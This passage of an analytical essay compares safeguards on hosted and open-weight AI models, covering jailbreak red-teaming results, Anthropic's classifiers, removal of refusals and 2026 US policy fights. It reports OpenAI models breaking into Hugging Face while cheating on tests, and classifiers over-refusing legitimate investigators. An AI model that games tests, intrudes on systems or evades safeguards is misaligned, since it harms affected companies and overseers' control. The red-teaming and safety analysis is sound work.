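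A careful developer has limited influence if its competitors are less careful. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. They may have tested the models privately and found them safe, but outsiders cannot verify this. Without a common standard, one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

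In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open models still did not mention tests in which the developer had tampered with the model. gpt-oss was still the only one they knew of that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The review is not evidence about models that Chinese and other developers released after that date.

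### What remains unsolved

Researchers do not agree on how to measure tamper resistance. They report the number of steps, tokens or examples that a safeguard withstands, or the computing power an attacker needs, and these measures are hard to convert into one another. Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked safeguards added after pretraining, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues also wrote that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The practical aim is therefore to make removal harder, and nobody has established how hard it can be made.

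Most tests also consider only fine-tuning. Attackers can instead delete parts of a model, merge it with another or use its answers to train a new one. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to alter its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning could fail against any of these attacks.

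Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. It does much less to make a model refuse harmful requests or avoid abusive language, which are matters of behavior more than knowledge. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Larger models may also learn a subject from fewer examples, so a filter that misses a small fraction of the relevant documents might work on a small model and fail on a large one.

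Some researchers have tried to train models on false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals receives wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues had difficulty getting a version of this method to work at scale. The training can also make the model wrong about related subjects, where ordinary users would rely on its answers.

Worst-case tests also have gaps. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Developers have no standard list of attacks to try, and trying every combination would be impractical. Without a standard list, developers can do very different amounts of testing and still claim to have tested the worst case.

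Casper and colleagues also reviewed ways to let people run part of a model without giving them all of it. Shevlane called encrypting the weights an uphill struggle in 2022, and it still is. Current methods for using encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of gpt-oss. A developer can also keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

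A more practical option is for the developer to delay publishing the weights and first let customers fine-tune the model through its own service, with few restrictions on their training data. The developer could then see what people would do with an open model while it could still withdraw access. But an attacker who expected the weights to be released later would have good reason to wait.

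## Hosted access and layered safeguards

A developer that never publishes its weights doesn't need safeguards that survive fine-tuning by outsiders, but it still has to deal with jailbreaks. The 2023 experiments had shown that refusals alone would not keep a hosted model safe, so the case for structured access had to rest on the provider's safeguards around the model: filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, banning accounts, checking users' identities and controlling fine-tuning.

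Fairly good evidence since 2025 shows that some hosted models have become much harder to jailbreak, at least for help with biological weapons. But the UK's AI Security Institute has eventually jailbroken every system it has tested, and in July 2026 testers could still jailbreak models from two large companies for a few hundred dollars or less.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a model's refusals fail on 10 percent of an attacker's tries, and a filter on the model's answers misses 5 percent of the harmful answers that result. The attacker then succeeds on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of tries, or one in 200. But trying again takes little effort, and the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.995^*n*. That chance is about 92 percent over 500 tries, but only about 10 percent if the provider bans the account after 20.

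The filter and the ban don't apply to downloaded weights. Even if the attacker leaves the model's refusals in place, each try succeeds 10 percent of the time, and nobody stops the attacker after 20 tries. An attacker who first removes the refusals will succeed almost every time.

| | Success per try | Within 20 tries | Within 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted: refusals and a filter that misses 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 92% |
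| Hosted: refusals and a filter that misses 50% | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Downloaded: refusals only | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The ban helps a lot in this example, but only if the attacker can't return with new accounts. Someone who opens seven accounts gets 140 tries and a roughly even chance of success, and someone with 25 accounts is back to 500 tries and a 92 percent chance. This is partly why checking users' identities matters.

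The calculation also assumes that the two layers fail independently. If a tester measured the filter's 5 percent miss rate on ordinary harmful answers, the rate may be much higher for answers produced by a jailbreak. An attack that disguises a request well enough to get past the refusals may also lead the model to disguise its answer, so that the filter doesn't recognize it. If the filter misses half of these answers, as in the second row of the table, the success rate per try is ten times as high, and a ban after 20 tries comes too late more than half the time.

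Successive tries also affect each other, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse a universal jailbreak after finding one. Suppose a project needs 30 separate answers. If each try has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the attacker will need about 6,000 tries on average. If instead one approach in 200 is a universal jailbreak that always works, the attacker will need about 200 tries to find it and 29 more to get the remaining answers. The first try is equally likely to succeed in both cases, but the second case is much more dangerous. Providers have therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to block.

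### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two language models used as classifiers to protect a third. One checks each request, and the other checks the third model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. It then had a model that does not refuse harmful requests write examples of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, the company can revise the list and generate new training examples.

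Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have done so, but had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

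The prototype was safe partly because it refused too much. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of real users' traffic and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. These are good results, but the paper doesn't show one system both withstanding human attackers, as the prototype did, and keeping refusals low, as the practical version did.

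The safeguards did less well in a later public challenge. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that four of them went on to get answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The last question took each of the four at least three hours, which suggests that even a jailbreak that had worked seven times needed further adjustment. The answers they got also tended to contain less detail than an unprotected model's, though this is partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

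In January 2026 Anthropic published results for a cheaper and stronger successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026). The researchers had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two original filters, because some answers look harmless without the request that prompted them. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each answer together with its request. To save money, they later put a cheap filter in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive classifier.

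Researchers tested four systems by paying people to try to make them answer eight questions. They classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
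| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid program | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The final system withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks while refusing one request in 2,000, and used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The evidence that it is more robust than the others is weaker than the table suggests, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the system had been no better than the original pair of filters, that many queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The estimate is rough, since it treats the queries as independent and they are not.

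Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. This is a reason for caution about the final system's clean record, which comes from the same kind of program.

### Whether the layers fail together

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on the independence assumption. The low-compute screen in their final system is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The other classifiers are separate language models that read the text. The researchers compared how the classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of two text-reading classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a text-reading classifier and the probe.

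Combining the probe with a text-reader stopped more attacks than combining two text-readers, even though two text-readers take more compute. An attack that fools one filter will often fool another of the same kind, so adding the second gives less protection than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The probe's mistakes overlap less with a text-reader's, but they still overlap. Both classifiers also learned from similar examples, so they may share gaps in what Anthropic thought to include. The attacks in the collection were old ones, while a new attacker would look for something that defeats both.

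Attacks that get past several layers of safeguards can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a difficult science exam. Its score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. A model degraded this way would poorly serve a novice who can't tell good advice from bad. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attacks vary a good deal in how much they degrade answers, and Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find ones that degrade them less.

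### The protections around Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first released a model with the full set of protections, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its safety policy requires AI Safety Level 3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out because the model was clearly better than its predecessor at related tasks. Anthropic therefore applied the protections as a precaution.

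Refusal training was only one of the layers. Classifiers screened requests and answers, at first only for biological weapons. Slower, more thorough programs reviewed conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that had got through. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets.

The last layer was a plan for repairs, an advantage that no open model has. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier to recognize them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, training on variations of the first half reduced the success rate of the second half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

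Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of the system would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which could mean more than 70 days a year. It had not measured this rate. The company considered it tolerable because it thought an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed each flaw. An attacker who needed only an afternoon's help could get it on a single day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic accepted that its protection against such attackers was weaker, and that it could not be sure they were less of a threat.

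The plan also depends on keeping the weights secret. Anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers, monitoring or later fixes, as with an open-weights model. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security measures along with the classifiers. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them at the restricted speed would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminals and other non-state groups.

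Anthropic also undertook to reassess its safeguards before offering a fine-tuning service, a sensible precaution after OpenAI's experience with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How long it takes an expert to break in

Most of the evidence on Anthropic's filters comes from Anthropic. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested several companies' models since 2023 and measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two hosted models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak. For the second, the experts had to invent a new one, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks worked on requests for help with biological misuse.

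This is a real improvement, but a specialist still needed only seven hours, less than one working day. The Institute expected a novice to take far longer, which is reassuring if the people who would benefit most from a model's help are novices. The difference matters less if an expert publishes the jailbreak and the provider is slow to notice.

The time needed for a jailbreak also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's attack team, reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The companies had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse. He also found that the latest models from different providers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Hours of expert time are a crude measure, as Davies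 said, because they depend on who the experts are and what they already know, but the differences are large enough to be informative.

Waiting for models to become more intelligent will probably not solve the problem. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in the models' scores on a science exam accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he thought providers were still a long way from solving the problem. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours.

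That summer, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AI Security Leaderboard*, testing the leading hosted models of four companies. They did the work for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization that had also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced attacker. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

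| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the experienced attacker's jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. None worked on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, including the two slightly older ones that FAR.AI also tested. All of these models are hosted, so hosting by itself evidently guarantees very little. Its value depends on whether the provider uses it to add other defences.

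The two models with zeros might still be breakable. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but work better against strong defences. The automatic scoring was also cautious, missing about 24 percent of the successes that people identified in a sample. A jailbreak that worked on 95 percent of requests might therefore have scored about 73 percent and not counted as universal. The researchers also did not measure whether the providers' monitoring, a separate layer, would have led to a ban.

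### What users give up

Every added layer also hinders people who mean no harm. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a provider that handled 100 million requests a day would block 50,000 of them. Most would come from people in a few professions, so a virologist could be blocked often by a system that the average user barely notices. When Anthropic retrained an earlier classifier to block new jailbreaks, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

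Hosted models can also refuse requests from researchers who test safeguards. Timm and colleagues needed other models to rate the harmful requests in their test set. Hosted models often refused, so the team used open ones, and had a jailbroken open model write many of the requests. Safeguards may also hinder companies under attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff while they were investigating a break-in, because the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack.

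Monitoring reduces users' privacy. A provider has to examine conversations to find misuse, and to recognize a plan carried out over several weeks, it has to keep records for at least that long. Anthropic says its monitoring is subject to privacy and data retention limits. Those limits protect customers but also restrict what the company can detect.

Layered safeguards also strengthen the provider's control over everyone else's use of the technology. Anthropic writes the list of forbidden content, decides when a model needs protection, judges whether the protection is good enough and chooses who is exempt. It published only a redacted version of its safeguards report, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the classifiers for security reasons. These omissions are sensible because a full description would help attackers, but outsiders have to trust the company on some points. The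 AI Security Institute can test a model and report its findings to the company, but companies, rather than the independent bodies Shevlane had proposed, still write most of the rules.

### Vetted access

Providers can reduce the number of users they wrongly block by verifying who those users are. In 2025 Anthropic began to exempt some customers from particular classifiers that would otherwise block their work. Its staff first check by hand that each organization is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the company's rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted customers and can switch the classifiers back on.

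A vetting mistake is less serious with hosted access than it was for Meta, which gave approved researchers copies of LLaMA's weights and could not undo the leak. A vetted user of a hosted model holds only a password or access key. If someone steals it, the provider can cancel it and check its records to see what the thief asked.

Vetting creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker who passed the checks under false pretences or stole an approved customer's key would face fewer safeguards than an ordinary user. Anthropic monitors for stolen keys and considers this kind of attack unlikely, but has not published figures that would let anyone check. The risk grows with the number of approved users, so a scheme that admits every biologist with a legitimate need will be harder to police than one that admits a few large laboratories.

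A small exemption scheme can leave out legitimate users. Anthropic offered exemptions to organizations with which it already had a relationship, which suits an established company better than an independent researcher, a small firm or a university in a country where Anthropic has few customers. Hugging Face's experience in 2026 also shows that a legitimate user may need an exemption urgently and unexpectedly. Manual checks are poorly suited to an emergency unless the organization has already gone through them.

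Exemptions would also be safer if the public version of a model could not do the dangerous work. At present, the public and approved customers use models with the same knowledge, so a jailbreak can give the public the capabilities reserved for approved customers. The modular training that Roland and colleagues have tested on small models might eventually let a provider offer the public a version without the dangerous knowledge.

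### Are hosted and open models equally unsafe?

For some models and some purposes, keeping weights private makes little difference, because experts can jailbreak hosted models too. A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find. Removing the refusals of a downloaded model costs even less (under $2.50 in Volkov's 2024 experiments), but neither sum would deter anyone with a serious plan. The AI Security Institute likewise found that open models took about as long to break as less well-defended hosted models, and as hosted models in subjects that their providers had not tried hard to protect.

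The claim is wrong about well-defended models in the subjects their providers protect. There, an attacker needs many hours of expert work instead of minutes, may get worse answers, and may lose the jailbreak within days. With an open model, the attacker needs to succeed only once, or can download a copy from someone who already has. Comparing attack success rates on a single day leaves out most of this difference, because hosting mainly adds the provider's ability to respond to attacks later.

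A provider can also learn about misuse and act on it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Either side of the open-weights debate can cite this case. People misused a hosted model despite its safeguards, but Anthropic found out, which the developer of a downloaded model would have had little chance of doing. It is not known how many other cases Anthropic missed.

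This evidence does not show that hosted models are less dangerous overall than open ones, because the best hosted models are more capable. Using other groups' data, the Institute estimated that the best hosted models were four to eight months ahead of open models in late 2025. An attacker could gain more from temporary access to a much better model than from permanent access to a weaker one.

The Institute doubts that anyone can ensure that all models with a dangerous ability will be well protected, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time. Good defences on the most capable models can still delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and widely available. The delay is useful only if governments and companies use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws or improving the screening of orders for dangerous materials.

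The protection that hosted access offers also depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards. An attacker whose request Claude or GPT-5.6 refuses can try Grok or Gemini, as Timm and colleagues pointed out. If a poorly defended hosted model is as capable as a new open one, it reduces both the benefit of other companies' safeguards and the marginal risk of releasing the open model. A government that restricted open weights on safety grounds would therefore have reason to set minimum standards for hosted models too, because attackers could otherwise switch to them.

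## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models, but a year later US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. By then even the companies defending open weights conceded that developers cannot control a model after releasing it, so the dispute was about how governments should respond. Much of it also concerned trade and dependence on Chinese technology, and the 2023 experiments are not relevant to either.

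### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that it came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, it also made investors doubt how long the American lead would last. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) said the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

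A ban on American companies using Chinese models might protect American developers' sales, but it would do little about cyberattacks, because criminals could still download the models.

Officials also accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. On 22 July, the director of the White House science office said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In April, the chairmen of that committee and the House Select Committee on China had warned two American companies by letter that distilled models could reproduce American capabilities "without equivalent safeguards".

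Distillation, like fine-tuning, can produce a model without safeguards. A developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its refusals, so the new model may have few safeguards to remove. Distillation may also give attackers better models on which to develop jailbreaks, if Zou and colleagues were right that their strings worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether strings developed on the Chinese models transfer unusually well to the American models from which they were allegedly distilled.

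### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Their arguments were mostly economic. They said open models let startups and universities build on an advanced model without training one, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

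The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still opposed a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also pointed out that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

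Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thought open models might be riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He asked for tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

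Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Research since 2023 suggests that it does help. Tamirisa and colleagues built their tamper-resistant safeguard on an open model, and other researchers could expose its flaws because they had the weights. Getting people to use safeguards is a separate problem, because someone misusing a downloaded model has no reason to install an improved safeguard.

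The signatories' comparison with open-source software fails for the same reason. People who run flawed software usually want the fix because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who has removed a model's refusals does not want them restored. The comparison works better for faults that harm a model's own user, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

Amodei also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories had been writing mainly about cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and may be able to fix it within days. The signatories could be right about software and Amodei about viruses, in which case a single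 rule for all open models would be wrong for one of the two fields.

### What mandatory testing would involve

Amodei wanted tests to determine whether open models pose more risk, rather than have governments decide in advance. The results would depend on whether testers first removed an open model's refusals, and whether they also fine-tuned it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Testing hosted and open models in the same way would still affect them differently. If two models could each give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer of the hosted one could add filters, monitoring and account bans, and a regulator might reasonably allow its release. The developer of the open one would have no comparable safeguards, so the regulator would probably have to block it. Two weeks after Amodei's post, the Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American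 AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalizing open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. This is a real drawback of testing, though it would affect only models that turned out to be dangerous. Amodei also welcomed recent industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Mandatory testing in the United States would share the weakness Amodei saw in a ban. A Chinese developer could publish its weights without submitting them for testing, and attackers could still download them. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because preventing such attacks is in its interest too. Without such an agreement, his proposal would mainly bind American developers.

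### Commercial interests

Forlini doubted the high-minded arguments on all sides, because everyone opposing the ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to depend on it less, so it has reason to want many smaller customers. Replit, a signatory, builds on other companies' models and gains when they are cheaper. OpenAI may have feared that the ban would set a precedent for government control over which models a company can offer.

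Axios reported that OpenAI and Google, which sell access to hosted models, signed only over the weekend after the letter appeared. This left Anthropic the most prominent company that had not signed. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

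The accusation fits Anthropic's opposition to a ban poorly, since a ban would have helped the company. It fits mandatory testing better, because a strict test could keep a free competitor off the market. But a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. Nvidia's signature is no reason to doubt that Hugging Face needed an open model that month. Academic researchers have confirmed many times that people can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so Anthropic's sales are no reason to doubt that claim either.

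### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on OpenAI's internal tests. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, Claude's safeguards misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. Five Democratic senators later wrote that Hugging Face "had to" use a Chinese open model because of the guardrails on American models, according to CyberScoop.

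This is good evidence for one of the signatories' claims, that defenders sometimes need a capable model whose use no provider can interrupt. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and working out what it does, which looks much like planning an attack, so a filter strict enough to hinder attackers will sometimes block defenders too.

The Hugging Face case is also the clearest one against the reported ban. Hugging Face is an American company, so a ban on American companies using Chinese models would have stopped it from using the model it relied on. The ban would not have affected the attacker, because OpenAI's models were neither Chinese nor open.

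A single investigation cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and the same lack of filters would have been just as useful to a criminal. Providers could also prevent some such failures by approving incident investigators in advance. The attack did not result from a decision to release or withhold weights. OpenAI had kept its models private, which protected the weights but did not stop the models from attacking another company during a test.

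Hugging Face had its own interest in the dispute, as a host of open models and one of the letter's first signatories. The senators were criticizing the government's sudden limits on American hosted models because they thought the limits would drive companies toward Chinese models.

### A testing framework that left out open models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary programme for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that officials had completed the plan for running the programme and would present it to companies on 4 August.

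People familiar with that meeting told The Straits Times that the tests would not cover open models from China. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said the tests would not cover American open models either. The framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art scores on tests of cyber ability, though officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these details come from unnamed sources.

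If those sources are right, the policy is almost the opposite of what the evidence on safeguards suggests. Testing before release is most valuable for an open model, because by the time of a later review people will already have copied it and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Exempting Chinese models is easier to defend, because their developers had little reason to give the US government early access and a voluntary programme could not compel them to. American officials can download and test a Chinese model once it is published, so defenders at least learn what to expect. The exemption for American developers lacks a similar justification, since companies such as Nvidia and Meta might well have cooperated.

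The administration objected to regulation in general. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said the administration wanted to support American open models. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Amodei. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the five senators, in a letter dated the day before the meeting, asked for a public framework set out in law.

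### Altered models in Congress

Lawmakers had by then seen models without refusals. On 22 April 2026, in a closed-door demonstration, a Department of Homeland Security research centre showed House members how models with safeguards differ from abliterated ones, whose refusals someone has removed. Politico described the demonstration in an article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The researchers had asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with safeguards refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

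Members also typed in their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans of Colorado said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

The demonstration was better evidence that refusals can be removed than what Tristan Harris told senators in 2023, because lawmakers could see it happen, but it was hardly better evidence of danger. A quick answer about a nuclear bomb may be wrong, and the main obstacle to building one is getting the material. The answers about kidnapping or attacking a crowd were more worrying because those crimes require less expertise, but the demonstration did not measure how much a model adds to what a person could find or think of alone.

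The audience did not turn against open models after the demonstration. In September a House subcommittee passed Evans's own bill to promote them, his office announced that day in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models and work with companies to support their adoption. It would also have the government publicize the risks of Chinese open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

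Removing refusals is as easy with American models as with Chinese ones, and the April demonstration used both. A policy that promotes American models and warns against Chinese ones therefore has to rest on other concerns, such as espionage, hidden behaviour or dependence on a foreign supplier. Another House bill would address security more directly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how well companies protect their weights and how secure open-source AI is.

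### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They wrote in the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that people could strip the safeguards from a new open model by the Chinese company Zhipu "for a few thousand dollars in compute". The 2023 finding was the same except for the price. A few thousand dollars is far more than the $2.50 that Volkov needed for Llama 3 in 2024, perhaps because the new model is much larger, but it would not deter a criminal group or a government.

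The chairmen had stronger evidence than the policymakers of 2023 that such a model might be dangerous. An American developer had reported in September that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for cyber operations so far. The agency's ranking is more independent than the developer's claim, but it compares the model only with other open models.

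If the developer was right, the marginal risk is greater than it was for 2023 models. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from using open models to find software flaws as low, partly because anyone could use hosted models for the same work. That reasoning fails when only selected users can access a hosted model with this ability but anyone can use an open model that has it.

The chairmen also described a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are closer to documented harm than anything available in 2023, but they do not yet show harm from safeguard removal. That would require evidence that the attacker ran altered weights and could not have got the same help from the original model or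 a hosted service.

Most of the chairmen's argument was about dependence. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) highlighted their comparison with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap network equipment spread across the United States before Congress paid billions of dollars to replace it. The chairmen thought models would be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

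Because of this worry, they recommended prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that they also proposed a national initiative to build American open models, with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities.

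These measures could reduce the risk that a Chinese model in a power company's software behaves in ways its users don't expect. They would not prevent an attacker from getting Zhipu's weights, a limitation Amodei had pointed out about bans in general. The proposed American models could be altered in the same ways, so the initiative would also need to address safeguard removal. Testers could partly address it by using the shared evaluation facilities to fine-tune each model for harm before release.

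The administration had been considering a milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people described the discussions to Reuters, whose report Hindustan Times carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. Reuters noted that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

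### Hosting sites, computing power and exports

Nobody can recall published weights, so some policymakers have looked for places where a government could still act. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints are the websites that distribute models, the computers that train and run them, and the companies that supply either.

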